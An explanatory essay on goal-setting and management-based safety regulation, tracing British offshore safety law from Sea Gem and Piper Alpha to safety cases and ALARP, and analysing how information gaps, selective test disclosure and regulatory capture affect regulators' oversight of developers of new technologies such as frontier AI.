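# Developer expertise, information gaps and capture in goal-setting regulation of new technology

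## What is goal-setting regulation?

Goal-setting regulation is law that sets the safety result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the means, which it must justify. Prescriptive regulation instead states in detail what a firm must build or do, while management-based regulation requires firms to analyse their own risks, plan controls and follow the plan. Governments use all three in industries where one accident can kill many people, such as offshore oil, aviation and chemicals. Lawmakers now face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The firm that designs or makes the technology is called the developer, or usually the operator if it runs a plant such as an oil platform.

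### One hazard, three kinds of law

Fire on an offshore platform shows the difference. The crew live close to large quantities of oil and gas and can leave only by air or sea.

The United States writes the requirement as a detailed rule, and an inspector can check much of it by consulting a drawing and timing the equipment. *Firefighting systems*, in the eCFR (the online federal code of regulations), requires a fixed platform to have a firewater system of rigid pipe, with hose stations or fixed water cannon protecting every area that holds production equipment. The pumps need enough fuel or power to run for 30 minutes during a shutdown, and the cables that feed electric pumps must keep working through 30 minutes of direct flame. The operator must get a government district manager's approval before installing the system and must post a diagram of it in a prominent place.

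Britain regulates fire and explosion safety on offshore platforms by setting a goal. Regulation 4 of the 1995 fire and explosion regulations requires the operator to take "appropriate measures" to protect people on the platform from fire and explosion and to secure an effective emergency response. It specifies no pipes, pumps or times in minutes. The operator also sets the performance standards for its own equipment, such as how long a fire wall must hold. *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the text of the regulation with official guidance.

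British law used to look more like the American rule. In 1978 the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that new regulations would require automatic detection and alarm systems, fixed extinguishing systems for special areas and various portable equipment (Hansard, 1978). Those regulations required sprinklers in the crew's accommodation. According to OEUK, the offshore industry's trade body, more sensitive smoke detectors have since made it possible to manage a cabin fire in other ways, which the 1995 goal allows.

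The management-based version of the requirement is also American. *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* in the eCFR requires a hazards analysis for every facility, carried out by people with experience of its operations. The analysis must cover the hazards, previous incidents, the control technology, and the possible effects on people and the environment if that technology fails. The operator must also write procedures for reviewing changes to equipment, staff or operating conditions before making them. On their own, these provisions do not favour one safety technology over another.

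Goal-setting and management-based laws both give firms latitude, and people often confuse them. After a fire, a regulator enforcing a goal-setting law asks whether the operator's measures were appropriate, while one enforcing a management-based law asks whether the operator did the required analysis properly and followed its plan. A US National Academies committee complained in the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that regulators often call management-based rules "performance-based" although such rules demand no particular safety outcome.

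### The safety case

A firm that is set a goal has to show that it has met it. In several industries it does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case for an offshore platform might include the claim that the crew can shelter from a gas fire until the lifeboats are ready. That claim would rest on calculations of the size of the fire, test results for the shelter's walls and timings from evacuation drills, and it may fail if any of these is wrong.

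Britain adopted safety cases offshore after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. The current law is the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences of each, and taken or arranged suitable measures against them. It must also show that its management system is adequate to ensure it complies with the law, that it manages its contractors satisfactorily, and that it has arrangements for audit. The auditor must be sufficiently independent of the management system but may be an employee.

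The process starts well before the platform does. For a new production platform it runs roughly as follows.

1. The operator sends the regulator a design notification early enough to take account of any comments in the design. The regulator must reply, even if only to confirm that it has none.
2. Before completing the design, the operator sets up a verification scheme, under which an independent and competent person examines the parts of the platform whose failure could cause a major accident or whose job is to prevent one.
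3. The operator writes the safety case and submits it at least six months before starting operations. For a mobile drilling rig the period is three months.
4. The regulator assesses the case. It can demand further information and changes, and the platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted the case. If the regulator considers the proposed measures insufficient and notifies the operator, operation is unlawful.
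5. Once the regulator has accepted the case, the operator must follow the procedures described in it. Departing from them is a criminal offence, subject to narrow defences, such as an emergency in which following the procedure would have been the more dangerous course. The operator keeps a copy on the platform, so an inspector can compare the document with what the crew actually do.
6. The operator reviews the case at least every five years and needs fresh acceptance for any material change. The regulator can order revisions at any time. If it finds the revisions unacceptable it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop.

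The regulator here is normally HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly. Since April 2026 the same regulations have also covered offshore carbon capture and hydrogen production, with HSE as the sole regulator. The amendment mostly added definitions and adjusted procedures, and left the core list of things to demonstrate almost unchanged. A prescriptive code would presumably have needed new chapters on hydrogen. Being able to cover new technology with so few changes is a large part of the appeal of goal-setting, but it also means the regulations contain little technical guidance for officials judging a hydrogen case.

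### ALARP

In Britain, the owner of a hazard must reduce its risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it, and may leave out a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. When inspectors of major-hazard sites assess the sacrifice, they first subtract any savings the measure brings the firm, such as lower plant replacement costs, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*.

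In an invented example, an operator expects to run a platform for another 25 years. It estimates the chance of a fire that would kill ten people at 1 in 1,000 a year, and a new fire wall would cut that to 1 in 5,000. This reduces the annual probability by 0.0008, so the wall would avert 0.0008 × 10 × 25 = 0.2 deaths over 25 years. At £2 million for each death averted, the benefit is £400,000. The wall costs £1 million but saves £200,000 in plant replacement, so the net sacrifice is £800,000, twice the benefit.

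An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the wall. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to build it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. If the cost were 20 times the benefit, the operator would have a strong case for leaving the wall out. The court's definition sets no threshold for gross disproportion, so ratios between these are open to argument.

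Suppose the operator's engineers had estimated the original chance of the fire at 1 in 10,000, with the wall still removing four-fifths of it. The benefit would fall to £40,000 and the ratio would rise to exactly 20. The legal answer would change because of one estimated probability, even though the wall and its price stayed the same. Under the 1949 definition, "a computation must be made by the owner".

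### Rules and goals together

*Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the British government, found that purely goals-based or rules-based regimes are rare and that most combine the two approaches, for example by attaching non-binding guidelines to a goal or exceptions to a rule.

For example, Regulation 4 of the British fire regulations sets the goal, while Regulation 5 gives the operator a management duty to identify possible fires, evaluate them and select measures. HSE also publishes an Approved Code of Practice with a special legal status. An operator that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers, while one that departs from it may still be within the law but, if prosecuted, would have to prove that it complied some other way. A cautious firm may well therefore treat such a code as a set of rules.

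American rules also mix goals with prescription. The eCFR firewater rule incorporates a standard written by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, and lets the district manager approve an alternative system in some circumstances. A platform subject to this rule must also follow the management rules. A goal-setting regime is therefore one that relies mostly on goals. Whether that is better than relying mostly on prescription remains an open question. *Goal-Based Safety Standards* (Rae and McDermid, 2012) examined whether evidence could settle it and reached no definitive conclusion.

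### Two problems with relying on the developer

Information asymmetry means that the developer knows things about the risk that the regulator does not. In the fire-wall example, the operator's engineers know how they arrived at 1 in 1,000, which leak records they left out and which assumptions they argued over. The regulator can ask to see the calculations, but it has to know what to ask for. The asymmetry is also a reason for giving firms latitude. The Transportation Research Board committee described the common rationale that many catastrophic risks arise from interactions specific to one firm or site, and that a regulator cannot write rules against risks it does not know about.

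Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. This can happen through bribery, but it may also happen when a regulator relies on the industry for information and recruits and gradually comes to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. Scholars disagree about when this kind of dependence counts as capture.

Information asymmetry and capture both weaken challenge, which is the independent testing of a safety argument by someone able to find its faults and free to reject it. Information asymmetry mainly makes the faults harder to find, while capture mainly limits the tester's freedom to reject the argument.

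### Five grades of checking

Goals can be subject to very different amounts of outside checking. The grades below are listed from the most direct involvement by the regulator to the least.

1. The regulator tests the product itself. An official starts the fire pumps and times them, or sets fire to a sample of the wall.
2. The regulator reviews the developer's argument. This is the British offshore model. Officials can question the case and refuse it, but the developer chose and produced most of the evidence.
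3. The regulator authorises the developer's own employees to find that the product complies. This is delegated certification, familiar from American aviation. The employees act on the regulator's behalf while the developer pays their salaries.
4. A third-party assessor, a body that is neither developer nor regulator, certifies the product or the firm's management of it. The developer often selects and pays the assessor.
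5. The developer declares that it complies, and its declaration is enough. This is self-certification. The regulator may look more closely later, perhaps after an accident.

The order reflects how much of the checking the regulator keeps, not how independent the checker is. A good third-party assessor may well be tougher on a design than an authorised employee of the firm that made it.

One regime can also use several grades at once, so the grade has to be established separately for each claim. Under the 2015 Regulations, British officials review the safety case, an outside verifier examines the critical equipment, and the operator submits its own statement that its list of that equipment and its maintenance arrangements are suitable.

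Regimes can move down the list for practical reasons. When the US Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the offshore regulator, was drafting its management rules, some commenters opposed having the agency approve each operator's plan. MMS's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Operations* reports that they thought the agency might lack the resources and expertise, and wanted a third party to judge the plans instead. The eCFR rules now in force require the operator to keep a documented programme and produce it on request, and they provide for independent auditors accredited by a government-approved body. Unlike Britain's rules, they do not require acceptance before start-up.

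The shortage of expertise is likely to be worse with a new technology than it was in offshore drilling, which was by then a mature industry with decades of accident records. A regulator needs people who know what a meaningful test would be and who can recognise a bad argument. Without them, the lower grades are easier to operate. The central question about goal-setting regulation is how far down this list a regime slides when the technology is new.

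## Why let the developer make the safety argument?

The case for letting the developer make the safety argument is that nobody else can make it well. Officials who write detailed rules have to know in advance which hazards matter, even though plants differ and the industry may change its methods before the rules take effect. If they guess wrong, workers can be killed even when a firm obeys every rule. Britain came to this view over 25 years of regulating offshore work in the North Sea, after trying two other approaches. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes this history, which supports some parts of the case much better than others.

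### From Sea Gem to Piper Alpha

Britain began with almost no offshore safety law. In the early 1960s the government learned there might be gas under the North Sea. It wanted the economic benefit quickly, so it copied its licence terms from onshore regulations of 1935. A licence holder had to follow the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told the industry to follow the Institute of Petroleum's model code of practice. The code had no legal force. If a company ignored it, the minister's only sanction was apparently to revoke the licence, and he had no power over contractors, who were not party to the licence. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem, operated by BP, sank and 13 people died.

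The inquiry into the loss recommended a statutory code backed by credible sanctions, as in the United States. It also thought that the industry was so large, and the evidence so complex, that generalisations "could well be both inapt and dangerous". Paterson points out that a detailed code is made up of such generalisations.

Parliament passed the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act in 1971 and left the detail to regulations, which ministers can change faster than a statute. Officials issued eleven sets between 1972 and 1980, starting with the registration of installations and the appointment of managers. According to Paterson, no substantive health and safety rules appeared until 1976, and the regulator later admitted that it had prepared those rules "hurriedly". Rules on well control (preventing oil and gas from escaping up the well) came last, in 1980. By then the Forties field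 had been producing for five years, and Brent and Piper for four.

This is the best evidence in the story that rules lag behind an industry, but it is weaker evidence that the industry was inventing too fast for anyone to keep up. Drillers had dealt with blowouts long before they reached the North Sea, and the Sea Gem inquiry knew of American rules that Britain could have studied. Much of the delay came from drafting the rules. A better-staffed department could presumably have had well control rules in force before the big fields started up, though keeping them current might have been harder.

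Parliament had been writing detailed safety law for onshore workplaces since 1833, and the problem there was how much of it had built up. A committee under Lord Robens, the former head of the nationalised coal industry, reported on it in 1972. One speaker in Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work* said the committee's proposals would sweep away nine groups of statutes and more than 500 sets of regulations. Robens called keeping this law up to date "an endless and increasingly hopeless task", according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*. The committee also thought that detailed rules from outside bred apathy, because people came to regard safety as the government's business. It wanted the main responsibility to lie with those who create the risks and those who work with them.

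The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied this approach onshore and created HSE. Offshore, the government applied only part of the Act, from 1977, and kept the detailed rules in force alongside it. The energy department's own engineers enforced both. In 1980 a review committee led by J. H. Burgoyne saw the inconsistency but left the arrangement in place. The North Sea therefore had both goals and prescriptive rules for the next eight years, and the disaster that followed did not test either approach on its own.

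On 6 July 1988, a crew on the Piper Alpha platform started equipment that another shift had not finished maintaining. The operator, Occidental, had permit-to-work procedures meant to prevent this, but communication between the shifts had failed. Gas escaped and exploded, starting a disaster that killed 167 men. The explosion disabled the fire-control systems, and two neighbouring platforms fed the fires by continuing to pump oil and gas into the shared pipelines. The manager on board took no initiative to save lives.

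Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990, all of which the government accepted. His reasons for recommending the safety case follow fairly directly from what happened that night. He thought rules about single components, such as a pump or a wall, were ill-suited to risks that arise when components interact. He also thought they encouraged firms to aim for compliance instead of assessing the risks of their own workplaces. And since the operator runs the platform from day to day, he did not think a regulator could take direct responsibility for managing its safety. He also found the energy department's inspections superficial, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the rules and how much to poor enforcement.

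Cullen wanted to keep some prescriptive rules. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that the new regulations should mainly set goals but that some detailed rules would still be necessary (Hansard, 1990). Tony Barrell, who ran HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, reported in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that Cullen also wanted tough minimum standards for accepting a safety case. Barrell was answering companies that hoped to negotiate everything case by case.

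### Four separate arguments

The British history contains four arguments for letting the operator make the case, and they do not all justify the same arrangement.

One argument for letting the developer make the safety argument rests on information asymmetry. Paterson notes that a government dealing with the offshore industry for the first time knows far less than the industry does. This is a strong reason to get information from the operator, but a weaker reason to let the operator decide what that information shows, since a regulator could in principle demand the data and draw its own conclusions.

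One argument is that an industry changes faster than officials can rewrite its rules. Paterson describes the regulator as entering a race it has no realistic hope of winning. If so, the law should avoid naming particular equipment. But a regulator can also avoid the delays of legislation by issuing its own technical standards or attaching conditions to each licence, and neither requires the operator to make a safety argument.

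Hazards also differ from one installation to the next. The Piper Alpha fires grew partly because pipelines connected the platform to two neighbouring platforms, and a general rule about firefighting equipment would hardly have covered that. This is a reason to judge each installation separately, but where there are only a few, the regulator could do the analysis itself.

Only the argument from authorship implies that the operator must write the case itself. Barrell said that the safety case was a way for the operator to understand and control its own risks, and that helping the regulator to watch the operator was not its only or even its main purpose. He considered the large effort it would demand from managers one of the main justifications for the regime. The operator would still have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. An official who had written the case would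 find it hard to hold the operator to account for faults in it.

This argument depends on who writes the safety case. If an operator buys one in and files it, the regulator still gets a document to assess, but the operator's managers learn very little from it. The 1992 regulations drew attention to quantified risk assessment, the numerical estimation of accident risks, for which operators often had to bring in specialist consultants. HSE later urged that managers, not consultants, should own the assessments. It also saw diminishing returns from making operators resubmit their cases every three years, and industry complaints of bureaucracy were growing. In 2005 new regulations replaced resubmission with a review every five years and required operators to summarise in the safety case how they had consulted their workers.

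### When is it better to make firms do the analysis?

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out when a government should make firms analyse their own risks. They sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work it applies to. Management-based rules apply to planning, prescriptive rules (which they call technology-based) to what the firm then does, and performance-based rules to the measured result, such as the amount of a pollutant leaving a chimney. A safety case combines a goal with compulsory analysis, so most of their reasoning about such analysis also applies to safety cases.

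They assume that a firm can generally work out how to make its operations safe more cheaply than the government can. The choice of rule then depends on how much it costs the government to measure results and how much firms differ, either from each other or over time. A sector counts as uniform only if most firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable.

| | Firms similar and technology stable | Firms differ or technology changes |
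|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Prescriptive or performance-based rules | Performance-based rules |
| Results costly to measure | Prescriptive rules | Management-based rules |

Where results are costly to measure and firms differ, the government cannot check outcomes or specify equipment, so management-based rules may be the only option. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of these rules in this situation "just potential", because they depend on whether firms plan properly and then follow their plans.

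The paper models a firm's decision to do so in two steps. The firm first decides whether to pay for planning. It then learns what it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan, and decides whether to go ahead.

- If the firm expects planning to pay for itself and the resulting measures turn out to be profitable, it will do both without any law.
- If planning looks like a waste of money but the measures would turn out to be profitable, the law need only require planning.
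- If planning looks worthwhile but the measures turn out to cost more than they bring the firm, the law must enforce the measures.
- If neither step pays, the law must enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation.

Enforcement works only if the expected penalty exceeds what the firm saves by disobeying. If a safety measure costs $2 million and the regulator has a one in ten chance of noticing that it is missing, a firm that cares only about money will install it only if the fine is above $20 million. A regulator that does not understand the plant well enough to notice missing measures will need very large fines or have very little effect.

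Their three case studies come from American regulation around 2000. The best documented is food safety. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but some meat must leave the plant before the results arrive. Processors' products also vary widely, from ground beef to meat-topped pizza. In the 1990s the Department of Agriculture, for meat and poultry, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for fish, began to require each processor to analyse its own hazards. The processor had to identify where it could control them, set a limit for each of those points and keep records. Salmonella in the department's meat samples then fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven food-borne bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

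Inspection results were much less encouraging. Three years into the fish programme, most processors still had plans that broke the FDA's rule. The agency visited each processor once a year and usually examined a single product line, which was not running on about half of the visits. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant continuously, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the plant had not completed its hazard analysis, the task for which the scheme relied on firms' superior knowledge.

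The second case is the chemical industry. After an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators made plants that handle dangerous substances analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures and audit themselves. Damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. That is encouraging, but the workplace safety agency adopted its rule only in 1992, half-way through that period, and the environmental agency followed in 1996.

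Massachusetts chose the lightest version, requiring firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because those projects saved money. The state's toxic emissions fell by 87%, faster than the national average, but emissions also fell faster than average in many other New England states without a comparable law.

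Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. They also warn that firms may treat the required planning as a formality, and that vague planning criteria make it easier for a firm to capture its inspectors. Tighter criteria would help, but they gradually remove the flexibility that was the reason for using this kind of law.

### A new technology with rare, severe accidents

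Results are hardest to measure when the goal is to prevent a disaster that has not happened. Coglianese points out in *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* that a regulator can hardly measure a firm's performance by the deaths it is trying to prevent. A clean record does not prove much either. The fire wall cut a platform's yearly chance of a deadly fire from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. If 100 such platforms operated independently for five years, the chance of no deadly fire on any of them would be 61% without the walls and 90% with them. A regulator that saw five years without a deadly fire could not be confident that the walls were there. With only ten platforms, which is nearer to the scale at which a new technology starts, the chances would be 95% and 99%.

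A new technology also fails the test of uniformity because its developers' methods are still changing, even if there are only three developers and they all build much the same thing. It therefore belongs with the food and chemical plants, where Coglianese and Lazer find the strongest theoretical case for making firms do their own analysis. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in the same group. They argue that AI tools are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules, and that uniform performance tests are hard to apply to general-purpose models. Most of the variety they describe is in the uses of AI, from self-driving cars to hiring software. This variety is a strong reason not to have a single rulebook for all AI, but the case against fixed rules for a handful of frontier models rests more on the speed of change.

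The number of firms also affects how closely a regulator can study each one. The American workplace safety agency's chemical rule covers more than 25,000 facilities, too many for any agency to write separate requirements for each. If a technology has three developers, a regulator can study all of them closely. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the number of sites relative to the regulator's resources is one of the main factors in deciding whether it should approve plans in advance. In their example, the "resource-starved" FDA reads fish processors' plans only afterwards, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart approves them first. They also recommend involving the regulator early when it is hard to specify what a good plan looks like. Both considerations favour advance approval for a new technology with few developers. Britain uses advance approval for offshore platforms.

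The evidence that this kind of law works is also weakest where accidents are rare. Officials could sample meat for salmonella and count the people who fell ill, so they had some way to tell whether the firms' analysis was helping. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that found less toxic pollution in states with planning laws and fewer food-borne illnesses after hazard-analysis rules, but these harms are also frequent and countable. Chemical accidents are the closest match to rare disasters from a new technology, and Coglianese and Lazer had little evidence on them beyond the fall in damage claims. They add that whatever stops a government from setting standards will also tend to stop it from recognising good management.

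### Being able to find a risk and looking for it

The rationale establishes at most that the developer is best placed to find a risk, not that it will look for the risk or report it. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which a firm would expect to lose money by looking. The firm is considering a study of its own operations that has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will go ahead if the study costs, say, $50,000. But if the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem whose solution benefits only the public, and the regulator would then make the firm spend $2 million on it, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000 before counting its cost. A firm that is free to choose will not do the study, and the public also loses the improvement it might have revealed.

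The law can require the study, but the firm still decides how hard to look for hazards and what to write down. It gains little by recording a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot on their own, especially one that is expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the hazards a firm needs its special expertise to find may well be the ones it has the best opportunity to hide.

A firm may also fail to look for dangers even when it is hiding nothing. Coglianese notes that a firm's own losses and legal liability may be less than the full cost of a catastrophe to society, and that firms may not take very improbable events seriously enough. Occidental had good reason to examine its permit-to-work system before the Piper Alpha disaster, because the system had already broken down in an earlier accident for which a court had fined the company. In Hansard, the opposition's energy spokesman,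 Frank Dobson, dates that accident to 1987 and says a worker died in it. Wakeham summarised Cullen's view of the senior managers as "too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained". According to Energy Voice, Cullen told an industry conference years later that management had "not accepted" several reports before the disaster that set out the potential for one.

Safety cases have not solved this problem. In the early 2000s, HSE inspectors working on oil and gas leaks began to suspect that North Sea platforms were deteriorating. HSE then had about 100 installations inspected, and in 2007 it reported that the main structures were reasonably well controlled but that pipes and valves were in decline. Operators had trouble keeping track of which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance, even though each was supposed to keep its safety case up to date.

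Paterson concludes that the approach is sound and that the regulator should concentrate on what the industry is not seeing. He considers this much more straightforward than writing detailed rules for such a complex industry, which he calls an "impossible task". It may be easier, but officials must still notice things that the people running the plant have missed or do not want to disclose.

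## What does the developer know that the regulator does not?

A developer knows more than its regulator partly because it has facts it has not handed over. It also has tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by working on a technology and cannot fully write down. The regulator can demand the facts, but to benefit from the tacit knowledge it needs access to the people who have it. A new technology also has hazards that neither side understands yet, and someone has to investigate those.

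Suppose the operator of the platform with the fire wall wants to convert it to produce hydrogen. The operator has records of past leaks, which it could easily send to the regulator. Its engineers can tell from experience which of those leaks nearly became serious, but they would struggle to explain how in writing. And perhaps nobody has measured how a hydrogen fire would spread through the platform's layout. If the regulator obtained every document in the operator's files, it would have the leak records and a little of the engineers' judgement, but it still wouldn't know how the fire would spread.

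AI policy has the same mixture. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks. It also reports a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of those risks. Better access to developers' files would supply only part of that evidence.

### Facts the developer has not handed over

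Firms learn about hazards in the ordinary course of business, from their own tests and from complaints by customers and workers, and they understand their products better (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson 2004, *Seeking Truth for Power*). This information is slow and expensive for outsiders to reproduce. When the FDA was building a case for regulating cigarettes in the 1990s, its chemists ran a painstaking test hundreds of times to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine, and learned nothing useful. The agency learned much more from industry informants and from patent applications in which tobacco companies boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine levels.

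Economic theory gives some reason to hope that firms will volunteer such facts. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but may stay silent or be vague. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six. Any seller with apples therefore does best to reveal the true number. Economists call this process unravelling.

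In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, and one of his examples is a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The firm can report or conceal each piece of its data. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, the regulator assumes that anything missing is unfavourable and the firm discloses everything relevant to the decision. If this held for safety cases, a regulator could get all the relevant facts by punishing lies and treating every omission as bad news.

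The result depends on assumptions that often fail for a new technology:

- The seller cannot get away with lying, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards for free. A regulator cannot cheaply repeat an engineering analysis, and it may wait decades for the accident that would refute one.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing. A developer may give away trade secrets or invite lawsuits. Small costs do no harm: *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can survive as long as every firm's information is worth at least as much to it, once revealed, as it costs to reveal. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suspected that the costs in AI are not small. They suggested legal safe harbours, without which developers may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks.
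- The buyer can take in everything. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, the seller may report the most favourable few. A short-staffed regulator with a long safety case to read is in much the same position.
- The buyer can respond to small differences in quality by buying slightly more or less. A regulator often has to accept a design or refuse it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines choices among a few actions like this, which can allow firms with better and worse evidence to make the same partial disclosure.
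- The buyer knows what evidence the seller has. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Dropping the assumption that the regulator knows what evidence exists does the most damage. If the regulator is unsure whether the developer ever ran a particular test, the developer's silence may simply mean that it has no result to report. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds, as a common theme in earlier models going back to Dye (1985), that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has no more. Milgrom had noticed the problem in 1981 and suggested treating the number of pieces of data as random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue the idea.

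A regulator can infer more from a developer's silence when the developer is more likely to have evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that, for a given rule about what the sender discloses, silence points more strongly to concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed. In a mature industry, the regulator can often list the tests that any competent firm would have run, so a missing one stands out. With a new technology, there may be no such list, and a developer can plausibly reply that it never thought of the test.

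### One passed test, out of how many?

In an invented example, a regulator thinks, before any testing, that a design is safe with probability 0.8. A safe design passes a certain kind of test with probability 0.95, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. For a given design, test results are independent.

Imagine 1,000 such designs, of which 800 are safe. If the regulator and the developer agree on a single test in advance, 760 of the safe designs and 100 of the unsafe ones will pass. A design that passes is therefore safe with probability 760/860, or about 0.88.

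Now suppose the developer can run up to four tests in private and show the regulator one pass. Almost all of the 800 safe designs will pass at least once. So will about 188 of the 200 unsafe designs, because each has only a 1 in 16 chance of failing all four tests. The regulator sees the same certificate as in the previous case but learns almost nothing from it, because the probability that the design is safe rises only from 0.80 to about 800/988, or 0.81.

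If the developer runs four tests and discloses four passes, about 652 safe designs and 12 or 13 unsafe ones would pass all four, so the probability that the design is safe rises to about 0.98.

| What the regulator knows | Probability that the design is safe |
|---|---|
| No test results | 0.80 |
| One pass, picked from up to four undisclosed tests | 0.81 |
| One pass on a single test agreed in advance | 0.88 |
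| Four passes out of four | 0.98 |
| Three passes and one failure | 0.73 |

After three passes and one failure, the regulator is less confident that the design is safe than it was before any testing, because safe designs rarely fail. A developer with that record has a reason to hide the failure. If it reports only the three passes, and the regulator believes there were only three tests, the regulator will put the probability that the design is safe at 0.96.

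Making the developer disclose its results in order would not fully solve this. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) models a sender that must reveal all earlier results when it reveals one, but can withhold later ones. A developer whose fourth test fails can hand over a complete record of the first three, so the regulator also needs to know when testing stopped.

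Even a regulator that knows there were four tests can end up accepting designs it would refuse if it saw every result, if its only options are to accept or refuse. Suppose it accepts any design that is at least 90% likely to be safe. Developers with three passes and developers with four might all show three passes and leave out the fourth result. About 93% of the designs in this mixed group are safe, so the regulator accepts them all, including those with a failed test, which it would have refused because they are only 73% likely to be safe. A developer with four passes has no reason to show the fourth, because its design is approved anyway. The regulator can prevent this by announcing that it will count any missing result as a failure, provided it is prepared to refuse designs on that ground.

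The 0.98 also relies on the tests being independent. If all four had the same blind spot and always gave the same result, four passes would provide no more evidence than one, and the probability would fall back to 0.88. To spot this, the regulator has to understand the tests as well as count the passes.

### Six ways to get the facts

If a regulator cannot rely on firms to volunteer information, it has to seek it out. Coglianese and colleagues describe six ways to do this and rate how well each serves two strategies. One is to find the firms or employees who already have some reason to share information, and the other is to give the rest a reason. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, based on American cases and interviews.

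| Method | Example | Finding those with a reason to talk | Giving others a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making approval depend on disclosure | Trial data for a new drug | Medium | Low |
| Compulsory reports and inspections | Studies of toxic chemicals | Low | High |
| Rewards and recognition | Exemption from routine inspections | Low | High |
| Voluntary requests | Surveys and site visits | High | Low |
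| Formal meetings | Public hearings, advisory committees | Medium | Low |
| Informal contact | Telephone calls | High | High |

Safety case regimes rely heavily on making approval depend on disclosure, which is a poor way to get full information from firms. A firm wins approval by supplying favourable information, so it has little reason to supply unfavourable information. For example, the drug company Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the drug Oraflex in the United States. Oraflex reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States before it came off the market.

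Firms have a stronger reason to disclose information when the law compels them to, but the regulator has to know what to ask for and can seldom prove that an answer is incomplete. David Kessler, who led the FDA during its tobacco investigation, recalled that "when the company gave us answers, we had no way to challenge them". The law on toxic chemicals required companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their studies of toxic substances or face fines of up to $25,000 a day. Yet when the EPA offered an amnesty, companies produced 11,000 old studies that they had never submitted. Some said that the rules had been unclear. The EPA could hardly have treated each missing study as a sign of bad news when it did not know that the study existed.

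Informal contact works well for both strategies because an official can ask follow-up questions and the source's competitors need not find out. Secrecy matters because firms in an industry often share an interest in staying silent. In one of the paper's invented examples, two firms each get a payoff of 10 if neither talks to the regulator. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing, so neither wants to go first. If the regulator can raise one firm's payoff from talking alone to 11, that firm will talk whatever the other does, and the other, expecting this, will talk too.

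A firm sometimes has its own reason to depart from its industry's shared position. In the 1970s, aerosol manufacturers jointly opposed a ban on propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson Wax then announced that it would stop using them, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and had little to lose. In an industry with only three developers, however, a regulator has fewer firms to approach, and the others can more easily guess which one gave it information.

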